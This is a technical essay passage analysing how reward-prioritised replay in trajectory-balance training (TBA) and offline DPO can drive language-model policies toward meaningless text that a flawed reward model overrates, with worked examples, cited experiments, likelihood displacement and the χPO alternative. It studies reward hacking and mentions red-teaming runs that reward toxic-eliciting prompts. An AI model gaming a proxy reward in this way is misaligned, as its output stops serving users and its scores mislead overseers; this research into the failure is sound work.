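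In the summarisation runs, the trainer draws 20 stored responses for each prompt in a batch. The setting m is the probability that these come from the most recent merge, which makes them at most 2k − 1 updates old. Otherwise, the trainer draws responses regardless of age, using one of two rules. The softmax rule selects a response with probability proportional to exp(score), while the uniform rule gives every response the same chance. Bartoldson and colleagues combine recent and reward-selected data because they expect that training only on high-scoring responses would make the policy less varied.

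The summarisation runs used the softmax rule with m = 0.5 and k = 10, and started with 10,000 responses already in the buffer. The mathematics runs used the uniform rule with m = 0.95. In summarisation, β fell gradually from 1 to about 0.76 over the first eighth of training, then dropped to its final value of 0.05 in a single step.

### The argument for amplification

The argument that sampling by reward amplifies worthless text has four premises:

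1. A worthless response with a high score gets into the buffer.
2. Sampling by reward draws it more often than uniform sampling would.
3. The extra draws leave the policy more likely to write it than uniform draws would have done.
4. The searchers receive the changed policy and write more responses like it, which also score highly.

If all four hold, the effect builds on itself.

### Getting into the buffer and staying there

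The trainer can sample only responses that the searchers have already generated. If the starting model produces a certain kind of response once in every 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 63% chance that the first 10,000 responses include at least one. As in on-policy training, long strings of improbable tokens almost never appear, so the argument applies mainly to short or familiar text, such as the bare "Thought Process:", and perhaps to repetitive text.

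The searchers in TBA's red-teaming runs, which reward prompts that provoke toxic replies, explore more widely, sampling at temperatures between 0.7 and 2.0. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between tokens, so a token that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes only 100 times less likely. This lets strange text into the buffer more easily.

The removal rule determines how long a response stays in the buffer. Bartoldson and colleagues state a rule only for red-teaming, where the largest buffer held 150,000 responses and dropped the oldest when full. They had adapted code from *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), which dropped the lowest-scoring responses instead. Under that earlier rule, a worthless response with a very high score would almost never leave the buffer. TBA eventually drops such a response unless the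 policy keeps generating it. When a searcher generates an exact duplicate, TBA keeps only the newer copy, which resets the response's age.

### How much priority changes the draws

Suppose the buffer holds 100 responses to one prompt, of which 99 score 1 and one piece of gibberish scores 3. Uniform sampling picks the gibberish in 1% of draws. Softmax sampling gives the gibberish a weight of e³, or about 20, and each of the others a weight of about 2.7, so it picks the gibberish in 7% of draws. If the gibberish scored 26 points more than the others, roughly the gap between Zhang, Huo and colleagues' strongest gibberish and GPT-5's answers, softmax sampling would pick it in almost every draw.

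These figures apply to single draws. TBA draws a group of responses for each prompt, and it repeats a response only if the buffer holds too few distinct ones to fill the group. If it drew 20 of the 100 responses, the gibberish would appear in about 80% of groups under softmax sampling and 20% under uniform sampling. It could fill only one of the 20 places, however high its score.

The same rule means that the summarisation runs may hardly have used reward priority. The searchers generated 20 responses per prompt, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that adding searchers covered more prompts instead of producing better responses to the same ones. If a prompt has exactly 20 distinct responses, a draw of 20 takes all of them, whatever their scores.

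The trainer also rarely returned to the same prompt. With eight prompts per batch and m = 0.5, it drew about four prompts per update without regard to age, or 1,024 over a run of 256 updates. The initial 10,000 responses cover 500 prompts if there are 20 for each. If the trainer chose prompts evenly, these draws included each of the 500 prompts about twice at most, so no single response could have been repeated very often.

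Red-teaming is different because there is only one prompt. The trainer can sample from the whole buffer at every step, so one entry with a very high score could appear in thousands of the 5,000 updates.

### Why extra draws need not raise the probability

Drawing a response more often does not necessarily make it more common in the end, because trajectory balance stops pushing once the residual is zero. Let f be the share of draws that go to the gibberish, and suppose the rest go to good answers with equal scores. Let g be the number of nats by which the gibberish still has to rise, relative to the good answers, to match the target. The batch estimate of the normaliser then gives the gibberish a residual of −(1 − f)·g and each good answer a residual of f·g. Multiplying the gibberish's residual by its share of the draws gives the size of the total push on it:

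push = f · (1 − f) · g.

The push approaches zero as g does, whatever the value of f. If the gibberish becomes too probable, g turns negative and further draws make it less likely. Raising f from 1% to 7% makes the push about 6.5 times as strong. The push peaks at f = 50%, where it is about 25 times as strong as at 1%, and weakens beyond that. If every draw is the same piece of gibberish, the push is zero because the batch contains nothing to compare it with. Giving extreme priority to high-reward responses would then waste the batch without making the gibberish more likely.

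A model trained to imitate the drawn responses learns to produce each one as often as it appears in the draws. If half the draws are gibberish, the model writes gibberish half the time. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, a model trained with trajectory balance on the same draws would write gibberish only 0.1% of the time.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* includes an imitation stage that TBA leaves out. After GFlowNet training, a fresh copy of the starting model imitates stored prompts that exceed thresholds for both toxicity and likelihood under a language model. The likelihood threshold can keep this copy from imitating gibberish that scores as toxic.

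### Why the stopping point may not protect a real run

A training run may end long before the push reaches zero. Suppose the 100 responses from earlier are the only possible ones, the reference policy writes the gibberish once in 10,000 times, and β = 0.2. As in the four-response update, the policy has a separate adjustable log-weight for each response, and the trainer makes each draw independently. To match the target, the log-probability of the gibberish must rise by 10 nats relative to that of the good answers, which would bring its probability to 69%.

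Suppose training stops when uniform sampling has closed a fifth of this gap, at which point the gibberish has a probability of 0.07%. After the same number of updates with softmax sampling, its probability would be about 18%. Both runs would eventually reach 69%, but a developer who stopped then would see a harmless policy with uniform sampling and an obviously broken one with softmax sampling. With β = 1, the target itself is only 0.07%, so drawing the gibberish more often would do almost no damage.

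TBA's schedule for β also moves the stopping point. For a response that scores two points above the others, the target log-odds are 2.6 nats above the reference policy's just before the sudden cut in β and 40 nats above just after it. A response that had already reached the old target is now 37 nats short of the new one. The buffer may still hold that response, whereas an on-policy run would already have discarded it.

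Sampling by reward also distorts the comparison within a batch. In the 100-response example, softmax sampling raises the initial residual of each good answer from 0.1 to 0.7, so each draw of a good answer lowers its probability seven times as strongly. This distortion can make decent answers less likely even when the scores are right. If half the stored responses score 0 and half score 2, the average score in a batch is 1 under uniform sampling and about 1.8 under softmax sampling. An answer that scores 1.5 would at first become more likely under uniform sampling but less likely under softmax sampling.

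The loss also does not directly constrain text that the trainer never samples, so a policy trained on a few kinds of response can neglect everything else. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) observed this in the closest available test, reported in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. About 6,400 correct expressions exist, so they could list them all. The table shows their results for ordinary trajectory balance with four ways of choosing stored responses.

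| How the trainer chose stored responses | Distinct correct expressions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward priority | 5 | 100% |
| A fixed mix of high and low scores | 104 | 99.9% |
| Reward combined with variety and length | 642 | 99.6% |
| Samples from the full list of solutions | 5,198 | 91.9% |

All four runs have the same target in theory, but the policy trained with reward priority wrote only about five different expressions, all of them correct. Wang, Lu and Wang describe this as a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which repeated training on a few early successes crowds out the rest.

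This is good evidence that the choice of stored responses can change the outcome of trajectory balance, but it does not show a rise in worthless text, because the rewards were exact. Also, no run sampled uniformly from the buffer. The policy learned its normaliser as a separate number, so TBA's batch estimate might behave differently.

### When reward priority helps

Researchers began prioritizing high-reward samples because GFlowNets often learn too slowly. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* reports that after tens of thousands of training rounds, GFlowNets could still produce low-reward objects more often than they should under the target distribution. The paper proposes drawing a fixed percentage of each replay batch from the highest-scoring objects found so far and the rest from the other objects.

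Vemgal, Lau and Precup (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer*, compared reward-prioritised replay with uniform replay and no replay. On a small grid with 16 high-reward regions, reward-prioritised replay was faster at finding all the regions and approaching the true reward distribution. The grid experiment used an older GFlowNet loss, not trajectory balance. In a molecule-design task, uniform replay performed almost the same as no replay, so the benefit came from choosing high-reward samples and not simply from reusing data.

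These experiments support the claim that prioritising by reward speeds up learning about high-scoring regions. The speed-up should apply equally to regions where the score is wrong, because the sampler has no other information about quality. Slow learning is a defect when the reward is accurate, but when the reward model overrates gibberish it gives some protection, which prioritising by reward would remove. Vemgal and colleagues could not have observed this effect in the molecule task because they defined a successful molecule by the same reward they used for training.

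### Whether the policy then writes more of the same

After the interrupted runs in the 100-response example, a searcher that writes responses in groups of 20 would produce gibberish about once in every 70 groups if the trainer had sampled uniformly. With softmax sampling, three or four responses in every group would be gibberish. TBA's buffer would not accumulate exact copies, but it would accumulate slightly different versions, and the trainer would draw each of them extra times.

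Recent responses counteract this to some extent. In the summarisation runs, on average half the prompts in a batch use responses from the latest merge. If gibberish has become more probable than the target allows, those responses will probably include it, and the loss will lower its probability. As long as good answers still appear in the same batches, the feedback should therefore make gibberish reach its target probability faster without going far above it. This offers no protection when β is low enough for gibberish to dominate the target.

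*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that sampling weights can reinforce what a policy already does. The experiment kept the replay mechanism fixed and changed only the weights on stored solutions. One version weighted each kind of solution by how often it appeared among the policy's recent correct answers, and the other weighted all kinds equally. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, equal weights preserved an average of 0.32 more distinct solutions per prompt. The advantage appeared in all five repetitions, with no detectable loss of correctness. However, the weights depended on frequency rather than reward, and all the solutions were correct, so the experiment did not test whether the same reinforcement occurs when meaningless responses receive high scores.

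TBA's red-teaming results are less clear. With GPT-2, TBA's prompts were less varied than those of the single-machine version it was based on, with an average distance between prompts of 0.42 to 0.49 compared with 0.65. With a Llama model, they were slightly more varied, at 0.35 to 0.37 compared with 0.32. The systems differed in buffer size, removal rule and the age of the data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of prioritising high-reward samples. Bartoldson and colleagues measured toxicity and variety but did not check whether the prompts made sense.

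### TBA's own buffer test

Bartoldson and colleagues also varied m in summarisation, the only test of TBA's sampling with a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The gold win rate was 0.67 with m = 0.4, 0.82 with m = 0.5 and 0.80 with m = 0.6.

The lowest value of m, which gives the most reward-selected data, had the worst result. But lowering m from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the share of prompts with reward-selected responses from 50% to 60% and also makes the training data older. Separating these effects would require another run with m = 0.4 and uniform sampling.

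Old data alone could explain the drop. In mathematics, TBA used uniform sampling, and Bartoldson and colleagues still found that m had to be fairly high. Other evidence suggests that related losses can work despite moderate delays. In *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), models trained on mathematics problems using responses generated 50 steps earlier, without clipping or importance weights. The comparison method, a heavily modified PPO, gave inconsistent results across models. In TBA's summarisation runs, however, a response could be up to 255 steps old, and β had changed greatly since it was generated.

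Chance could also explain the difference, since Bartoldson and colleagues report only one win rate for each setting and describe the results as fluctuating. Nearly all the difference lies between the 0.4 and 0.5 settings, and the win rate falls slightly between 0.5 and 0.6. A win rate also does not distinguish a slightly worse summary from a meaningless one. In the published version of the paper, they say that sampling by reward and recency brings further gains as the system generates more data. This claim also does not separate the effect of reward from that of recency.

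### Ranking by advantage, freshness or difficulty

Most other recent replay methods for language models aim to reduce computation while limiting the damage from old data. *ReFlow* (2026), for example, notes that replay reduces the need for new responses but may bias training and hinder convergence. Experiments with these methods generally use rewards that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about false scores. The methods' ranking rules would still treat high-scoring gibberish very differently.

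*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* tested sampling stored trajectories by the size of their reward, with large penalties counting as much as large successes. With this priority alone, models did worse than with on-policy training on all seven main tasks. On a search-based question-answering task, peak success fell from 51% to 34%. The full method, FreshPER, also halves each trajectory's priority about every 350 training steps, and it raised peak success to 74%. Prioritising by reward can therefore work well when old trajectories lose priority. The comparison didn't include uniform replay, so it doesn't show how much of the initial drop came from ranking by reward and how much from reusing old data.

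FreshPER raises the size of the reward to the power 0.6. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues' strongest attack, the gibberish scored 43.8 and GPT-5's answers scored 17.5. With these scores, FreshPER would initially give the gibberish 1.7 times the weight of a good answer, whereas a softmax would give it about 260 billion times the weight. But FreshPER's ratio depends on where the reward model's zero is. If the developer shifted the scores so that good answers averaged zero, FreshPER would give the gibberish far more weight relative to them, while the softmax weights would stay the same.

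Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, rank responses by the absolute size of their advantage, which is the reward's distance from the group average in standard deviations. They aim to reuse unusual responses, such as the only correct answer in a group. With a flawed reward model, the unusual response could instead be the only gibberish in the group. If the other seven responses were good answers with equal scores, the gibberish's advantage would be seven times as large as each of theirs in absolute size, however high its score. Yoo and colleagues use the square root of the advantage's absolute size when sampling, which reduces the ratio to 2.6.

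They also delete every response after 10 training steps and keep all the fresh responses in each batch. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 29.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for GRPO without replay and 26.9% for uniform replay, although uniform replay also differed by mixing old and fresh responses in a single pool. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, prioritising by advantage also beat uniform sampling of individual responses.

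GRPO has no equivalent of a zero residual. A stored response keeps its original advantage, so each repeated draw pushes its probability in the same direction. Clipping limits this push. In this method, it stops further increases in a token's probability once that probability is 28% above its value when the policy wrote the response. Over 200 tokens, increases of that size raise the response's log-probability by 49 nats. Unlike the stopping point in trajectory balance, this limit does not depend on the reference policy.

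Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, replay only answers that a checker has marked as correct. They train a model, collect its successful answers, then restart training with two of these added to every 16 fresh ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 38.2% to 39.9%, and adding failed answers brought no measurable further gain. This procedure could be risky with a flawed reward, because if the first run had ended in high-scoring gibberish, the collected answers would contain plenty of it and the second run would train on it from the start.

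The table compares the response-level rules when one gibberish response scores 43.8 and good answers score 17.5. The researchers did not test this case, so the weights come from their formulas.

| Method | What determines the weight | Weight of gibberish relative to a good answer | When it leaves the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBA, softmax rule | exp(score) | About 260 billion | When it is the oldest (red-teaming runs) |
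| FreshPER | Size of reward, reduced with age | 1.7 at equal age | When its reduced priority is the lowest |
| Yoo and colleagues | Size of advantage | 2.6 | After 10 training steps |
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | Equal weight for all accepted answers | 1 | Never, since the pool is fixed in advance |

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) ranks problems by difficulty, which avoids storing responses. Each problem's priority is p(1 − p), where p is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. The priority is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. If a meaningless response began to earn false rewards on a problem that the policy could not solve, the problem's priority would rise at first. It would then fall to zero as every attempt came to earn the false reward, but by then the policy would have learned to produce the response.

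Fatemi also warns that choosing informative problems makes updates larger, so a learning rate suited to uniform sampling may be too high. The same could happen in TBA because, early in training, the highest-scoring response in a batch has the most negative residual.

No published experiment directly tests whether sampling by reward makes a policy trained with trajectory balance write meaningless text more often. Such an experiment would train policies against a flawed reward model, vary only the sampling weights of stored responses, and count the meaningless responses each policy writes afterwards.

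## How DPO degrades without a separate reward model

In its original, offline form, DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons. No network scores new text during training, so the policy cannot be rewarded for gibberish that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. Quality still falls if training goes on too long, because the comparisons do not determine the probability of most possible text.

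### From the target distribution to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the rearranged formula for the target distribution, in which a response's reward is β · log(π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Substituting the policy in training for π_target, and putting the difference into the usual loss for reward models, gives the DPO loss:

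loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and m is the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO therefore fits a reward model in the form of a language model. Multiplying π_ref by exp(implicit reward/β) gives exactly π, so the policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward and needs no reinforcement learning afterwards. For the same reason, any error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy's probabilities.

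Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.13 takes a margin of 2, which means raising the chosen response by 20 nats relative to the rejected one. Each update follows the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

The factor σ(−m) shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at a margin of 2, but it never reaches zero. Most pairs appear in the data with a single label, so their loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin.

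Unlike DPO, two related methods stop widening the margin m once it reaches 1. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's loss, −log σ(m), with (m − 1)², which pulls the margin back if it exceeds 1. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 nats. Researchers call this family of methods direct alignment algorithms.

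Offline DPO never receives scores for new responses. It therefore only loosely fits the description in Wang and colleagues' survey, which groups DPO with reinforcement learning as methods that push a policy toward responses that a proxy misjudges. Offline DPO can directly raise the probability of a 2,048-token string of gibberish only if that string is in the dataset. DPO loses this protection if developers generate new pairs during training and let a reward model label them.

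### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of over-optimisation in these methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

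Because these methods have no separate proxy reward, the usual definition of over-optimisation does not strictly apply. Rafailov and colleagues instead measured how the win rate changed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With all three losses, it rose with KL up to a point and then fell. When β was small enough to allow a large KL, most runs reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing.

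At that point the model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so overfitting to repeated examples cannot explain the decline. With DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs both had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better on both measures.

Both model size and the choice of loss affected how much the models degraded. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than the other two losses at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This suggests that DPO's lack of a stopping point is part of the problem, but a stopping point alone is not enough, since SLiC also has one, at a margin of 1, and did about as badly as DPO.

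Length explains some of the behaviour. The smallest model's implicit reward tracked response length much more closely than the larger models' did. However, correcting for length did not remove the decline in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about equally well. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason. Smaller tests with Gemma2-2B on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness showed the same rise and fall for DPO and SLiC.

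### What the loss leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The dataset contains two comparisons, one in which a rater preferred A to B and one in which a rater preferred B to A. The total loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or 1.39. The margin is zero whenever the policy gives A and B the same probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore minimises the loss, and so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Making A and B ever rarer leads to (0, 0, 1), a policy that always writes C, and the loss stays the same all the way there. No rater has ever seen C, and it could be gibberish.

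The contradictory labels only give the DPO loss a finite minimum. Without them, very different policies can still have the same loss. Suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to responses A, B and C, β = 0.1, and the data contain only the judgement that A is better than B. One policy produces A 80% of the time and almost never produces B. Another produces C 99.9% of the time and A only 0.1% of the time, with B rarer than A by the same factor as in the first policy. Both have a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13, but the second makes the preferred response 400 times rarer than it was under the reference policy.

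These examples prove that the loss permits a bad policy, but not that training produces one. In the first, the reference policy already has the lowest possible loss, so training would not change it. In the second, training a policy with a separate adjustable log-weight for each response would raise A's log-weight, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, which soon makes A almost certain. The danger comes from shared parameters, because when a network adjusts its parameters to separate A from B, it also changes the probability of C, and no term in the loss counteracts this change.

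To see what a network would do, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree in which a policy makes three choices, each with three options, so there are only 27 possible sequences and all of them can be tracked. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, usually to a few of them, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, and in one run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Such variation is natural if the loss has many equally good solutions.

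Real runs use far more than one comparison, but their comparisons still cover few of the possible responses. Trajectory balance has the same problem, since a buffer that contains only A and B doesn't constrain the probability of C either. But the policy can later generate C, and the reward model will then score it. If the score is right, the next updates correct the mistake, whereas offline DPO has no way to correct it.

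Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a token-level mechanism. They read a DPO-trained model's preference for each next token as an estimate of the reward that will follow. The estimate for the start of a response then depends on the estimates for all its continuations, including those absent from the data. With a small β, the highest of these estimates dominates, so one overestimated continuation can make that start more likely. They offer this as an interpretation and have not tested it separately.

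### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO often makes both answers in a preference pair less likely, even the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability the two answers lose goes to other text.

Some decline in the likelihood of preferred answers is unavoidable. Developers usually train the reference policy on these answers first, so they resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the earlier two-response example, the target policy at β = 1 earns more reward than the reference policy, but the average log-probability of reference samples is 0.06 nats lower. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this decline and again found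 a rise followed by a fall, with improvement at moderate drops in likelihood and damage only at larger ones.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, training Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like that of SLiC. The best models gave preferred answers an intermediate likelihood. Models that gave them higher likelihood recalled facts better, while those that gave them slightly lower likelihood produced more varied and generally better answers to open-ended prompts.

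Shi and colleagues also examined the ten most probable next tokens at each step for signs that likelihood had dropped too far. With DPO and IPO, the probabilities of these ten tokens first became more even, as other tokens became nearly as probable as those of the preferred answer. Later the probabilities became less even, often at about the point where quality began to fall. Shi and colleagues infer that tokens people would not choose had by then become more probable than the preferred ones. With the hinge loss, the ten tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which makes output more random and can cause a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

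This could lead to meaningless text even without a high score, because the text gains probability only as a result of other text losing it. The evidence is indirect, since Shi and colleagues measured token probabilities and win rates but did not count nonsensical answers. Their judge was also a reward model, which might not have detected some of the damage.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability lost by the preferred answer goes to text that is as good, and catastrophic if it goes to text that is much worse. They produced catastrophic displacement by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from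 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a list of numbers that belongs to the token. Suppose the list has just one number, which measures agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The model starts with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. The internal state can favour "No" over "Never" only by moving towards agreement, which helps "Yes" even more. After a move of one unit, "Never" has a probability of 2%, "No" 51% and "Yes" 47%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8 to 22, which lowers the loss, but the probability that both tokens lost has gone to "Yes".

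Real tokens have thousands of such numbers, and training changes them as well as the internal state, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same principle holds. The tokens that gain the most probability are those that line up with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens. If those two tokens are similar, their shared meaning cancels out, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite meaning.

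The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The share of requests it refused dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to distinguish one refusal from another. The responses that became more likely were harmful but fluent and on topic, not gibberish.

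Razin and colleagues devised a score for how similar the model's internal states are across the two answers in a pair. Training on the 512 pairs with the highest scores sharply lowered the likelihood of preferred answers, whereas training on those with the lowest scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores increased refusals. Adding a term that rewards high likelihood of preferred answers also prevented the drop in likelihood, but it increased refusals less.

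DPO has helped many models follow general instructions better, and Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is probably harmless in much of that work. Later research has refined their account but not overturned it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proved that the preferred answer's probability can fall when the two answers are similar, and that the outcome also depends on their starting probabilities. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair also raises the likelihood of paraphrases of the preferred answer, and suggested this as a cause of displacement. *LeanPO* (2025) extends the concern to models that answer questions about videos.

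The problem remains open in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers to zero, and looks for penalties that prevent it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct alignment.

### How well the implicit reward judges new text

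The implicit reward determines the policy, so how well it generalises matters even if nobody uses it to score anything. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared it with a separately trained reward model. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but across five settings that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

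Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness of DPO's implicit reward to how it is computed. It adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so it depends much more on the exact words than an ordinary reward model's score does. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal state that largely reflects meaning.

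The clearest test used prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained an ordinary reward model and DPO's implicit reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had lowered the implicit reward of agreeing paraphrases relative to disagreeing ones.

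The difference was smaller on realistic data. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit reward did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code, so its weakness is specific to changes of wording.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both doesn't explain why it does worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A model trained as in DPO recognised correct routes 99% of the time but could not generate any.

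The distinction between recognising and generating also applies to gibberish, because DPO can give a string a high implicit reward while the policy remains very unlikely to write it. Suppose a string has a log-probability of −20,500 nats under the reference policy, and DPO accidentally raises it by 1,000 nats. With β = 0.1, its implicit reward is then 100, far above that of any good answer, but the policy still has no realistic chance of writing it. The error would matter if someone used the implicit reward to rank text from another source. For the policy's own output, the dangerous errors involve text that was already fairly likely. None of these accuracy tests included gibberish, so we don't know how implicit rewards compare with ordinary ones on such text.

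### Why a KL penalty does not make up for missing data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty in DPO's derivation is too weak to keep down the probability of text that the comparisons do not cover. They propose a replacement, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation).

Their argument uses a coverage coefficient, which measures how much data from the reference policy reveals about another policy:

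C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from π.

C is 1 for the reference policy itself and 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives half the time. If a reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the reference policy, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on responses from π is at most √C(π) · ε.

KL does not limit the coverage coefficient C. In an earlier example, a policy increased the frequency of one kind of worthless response from one in a million to one in a hundred with a KL of only 0.08 nats. Its C is about 101, so the average reward error could be ten times as large as under the reference policy. Basing the penalty on C, which amounts to using the chi-squared divergence, penalises the policy for moving towards responses about which the data provides little information.

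χPO does this by changing one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

z + log z.

The log z term keeps the derivation valid, because the chi-squared penalty alone could set some probabilities to exactly zero. For a response that becomes more likely, z soon outweighs log z, so the ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 11, compared with e^10, or about 22,000, under a KL penalty. χPO also clips the margin to a fixed range.

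Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and n comparisons. With n = 100, the reference policy gives a decent answer 50% of the time, each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time, and a useless answer the remaining 49%. The decent answer is worth 0.5. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison, in which case the learner has to guess. The table shows the optimal policies after a wrong guess, calculated from the two formulas.

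| β | Penalty | Decent answer | Worthless rare answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | KL (DPO) | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | Mixed (χPO) | 78% | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | KL (DPO) | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | Mixed (χPO) | 93% | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | KL (DPO) | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | Mixed (χPO) | 95% | 5.1% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.2, DPO does slightly better, but no value of β takes the DPO policy above about 0.42 in this example. At β = 0.1, the worthless answer has overtaken the decent one, as the overtaking condition predicts for any β below 1/(2 log n), or 0.109. DPO has also lowered the probability of both answers in the data. This is likelihood displacement again, here because the learner has extrapolated a high reward to an answer that nobody compared.

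### What the χPO guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy trained by χPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(N) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, N the number of policies the network could represent, and V a limit on differences in implicit reward. The bound requires good coverage only of π*, a condition called single-policy coverage. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well, however badly the data covers everything else. In the example, the policy that always gives the decent answer has a C of 2, so χPO can match it. The policy that always gives the best rare answer has a C of 200, and no method could reliably find it from 100 comparisons. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the network could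 represent, and for a language model that includes policies that write only gibberish.

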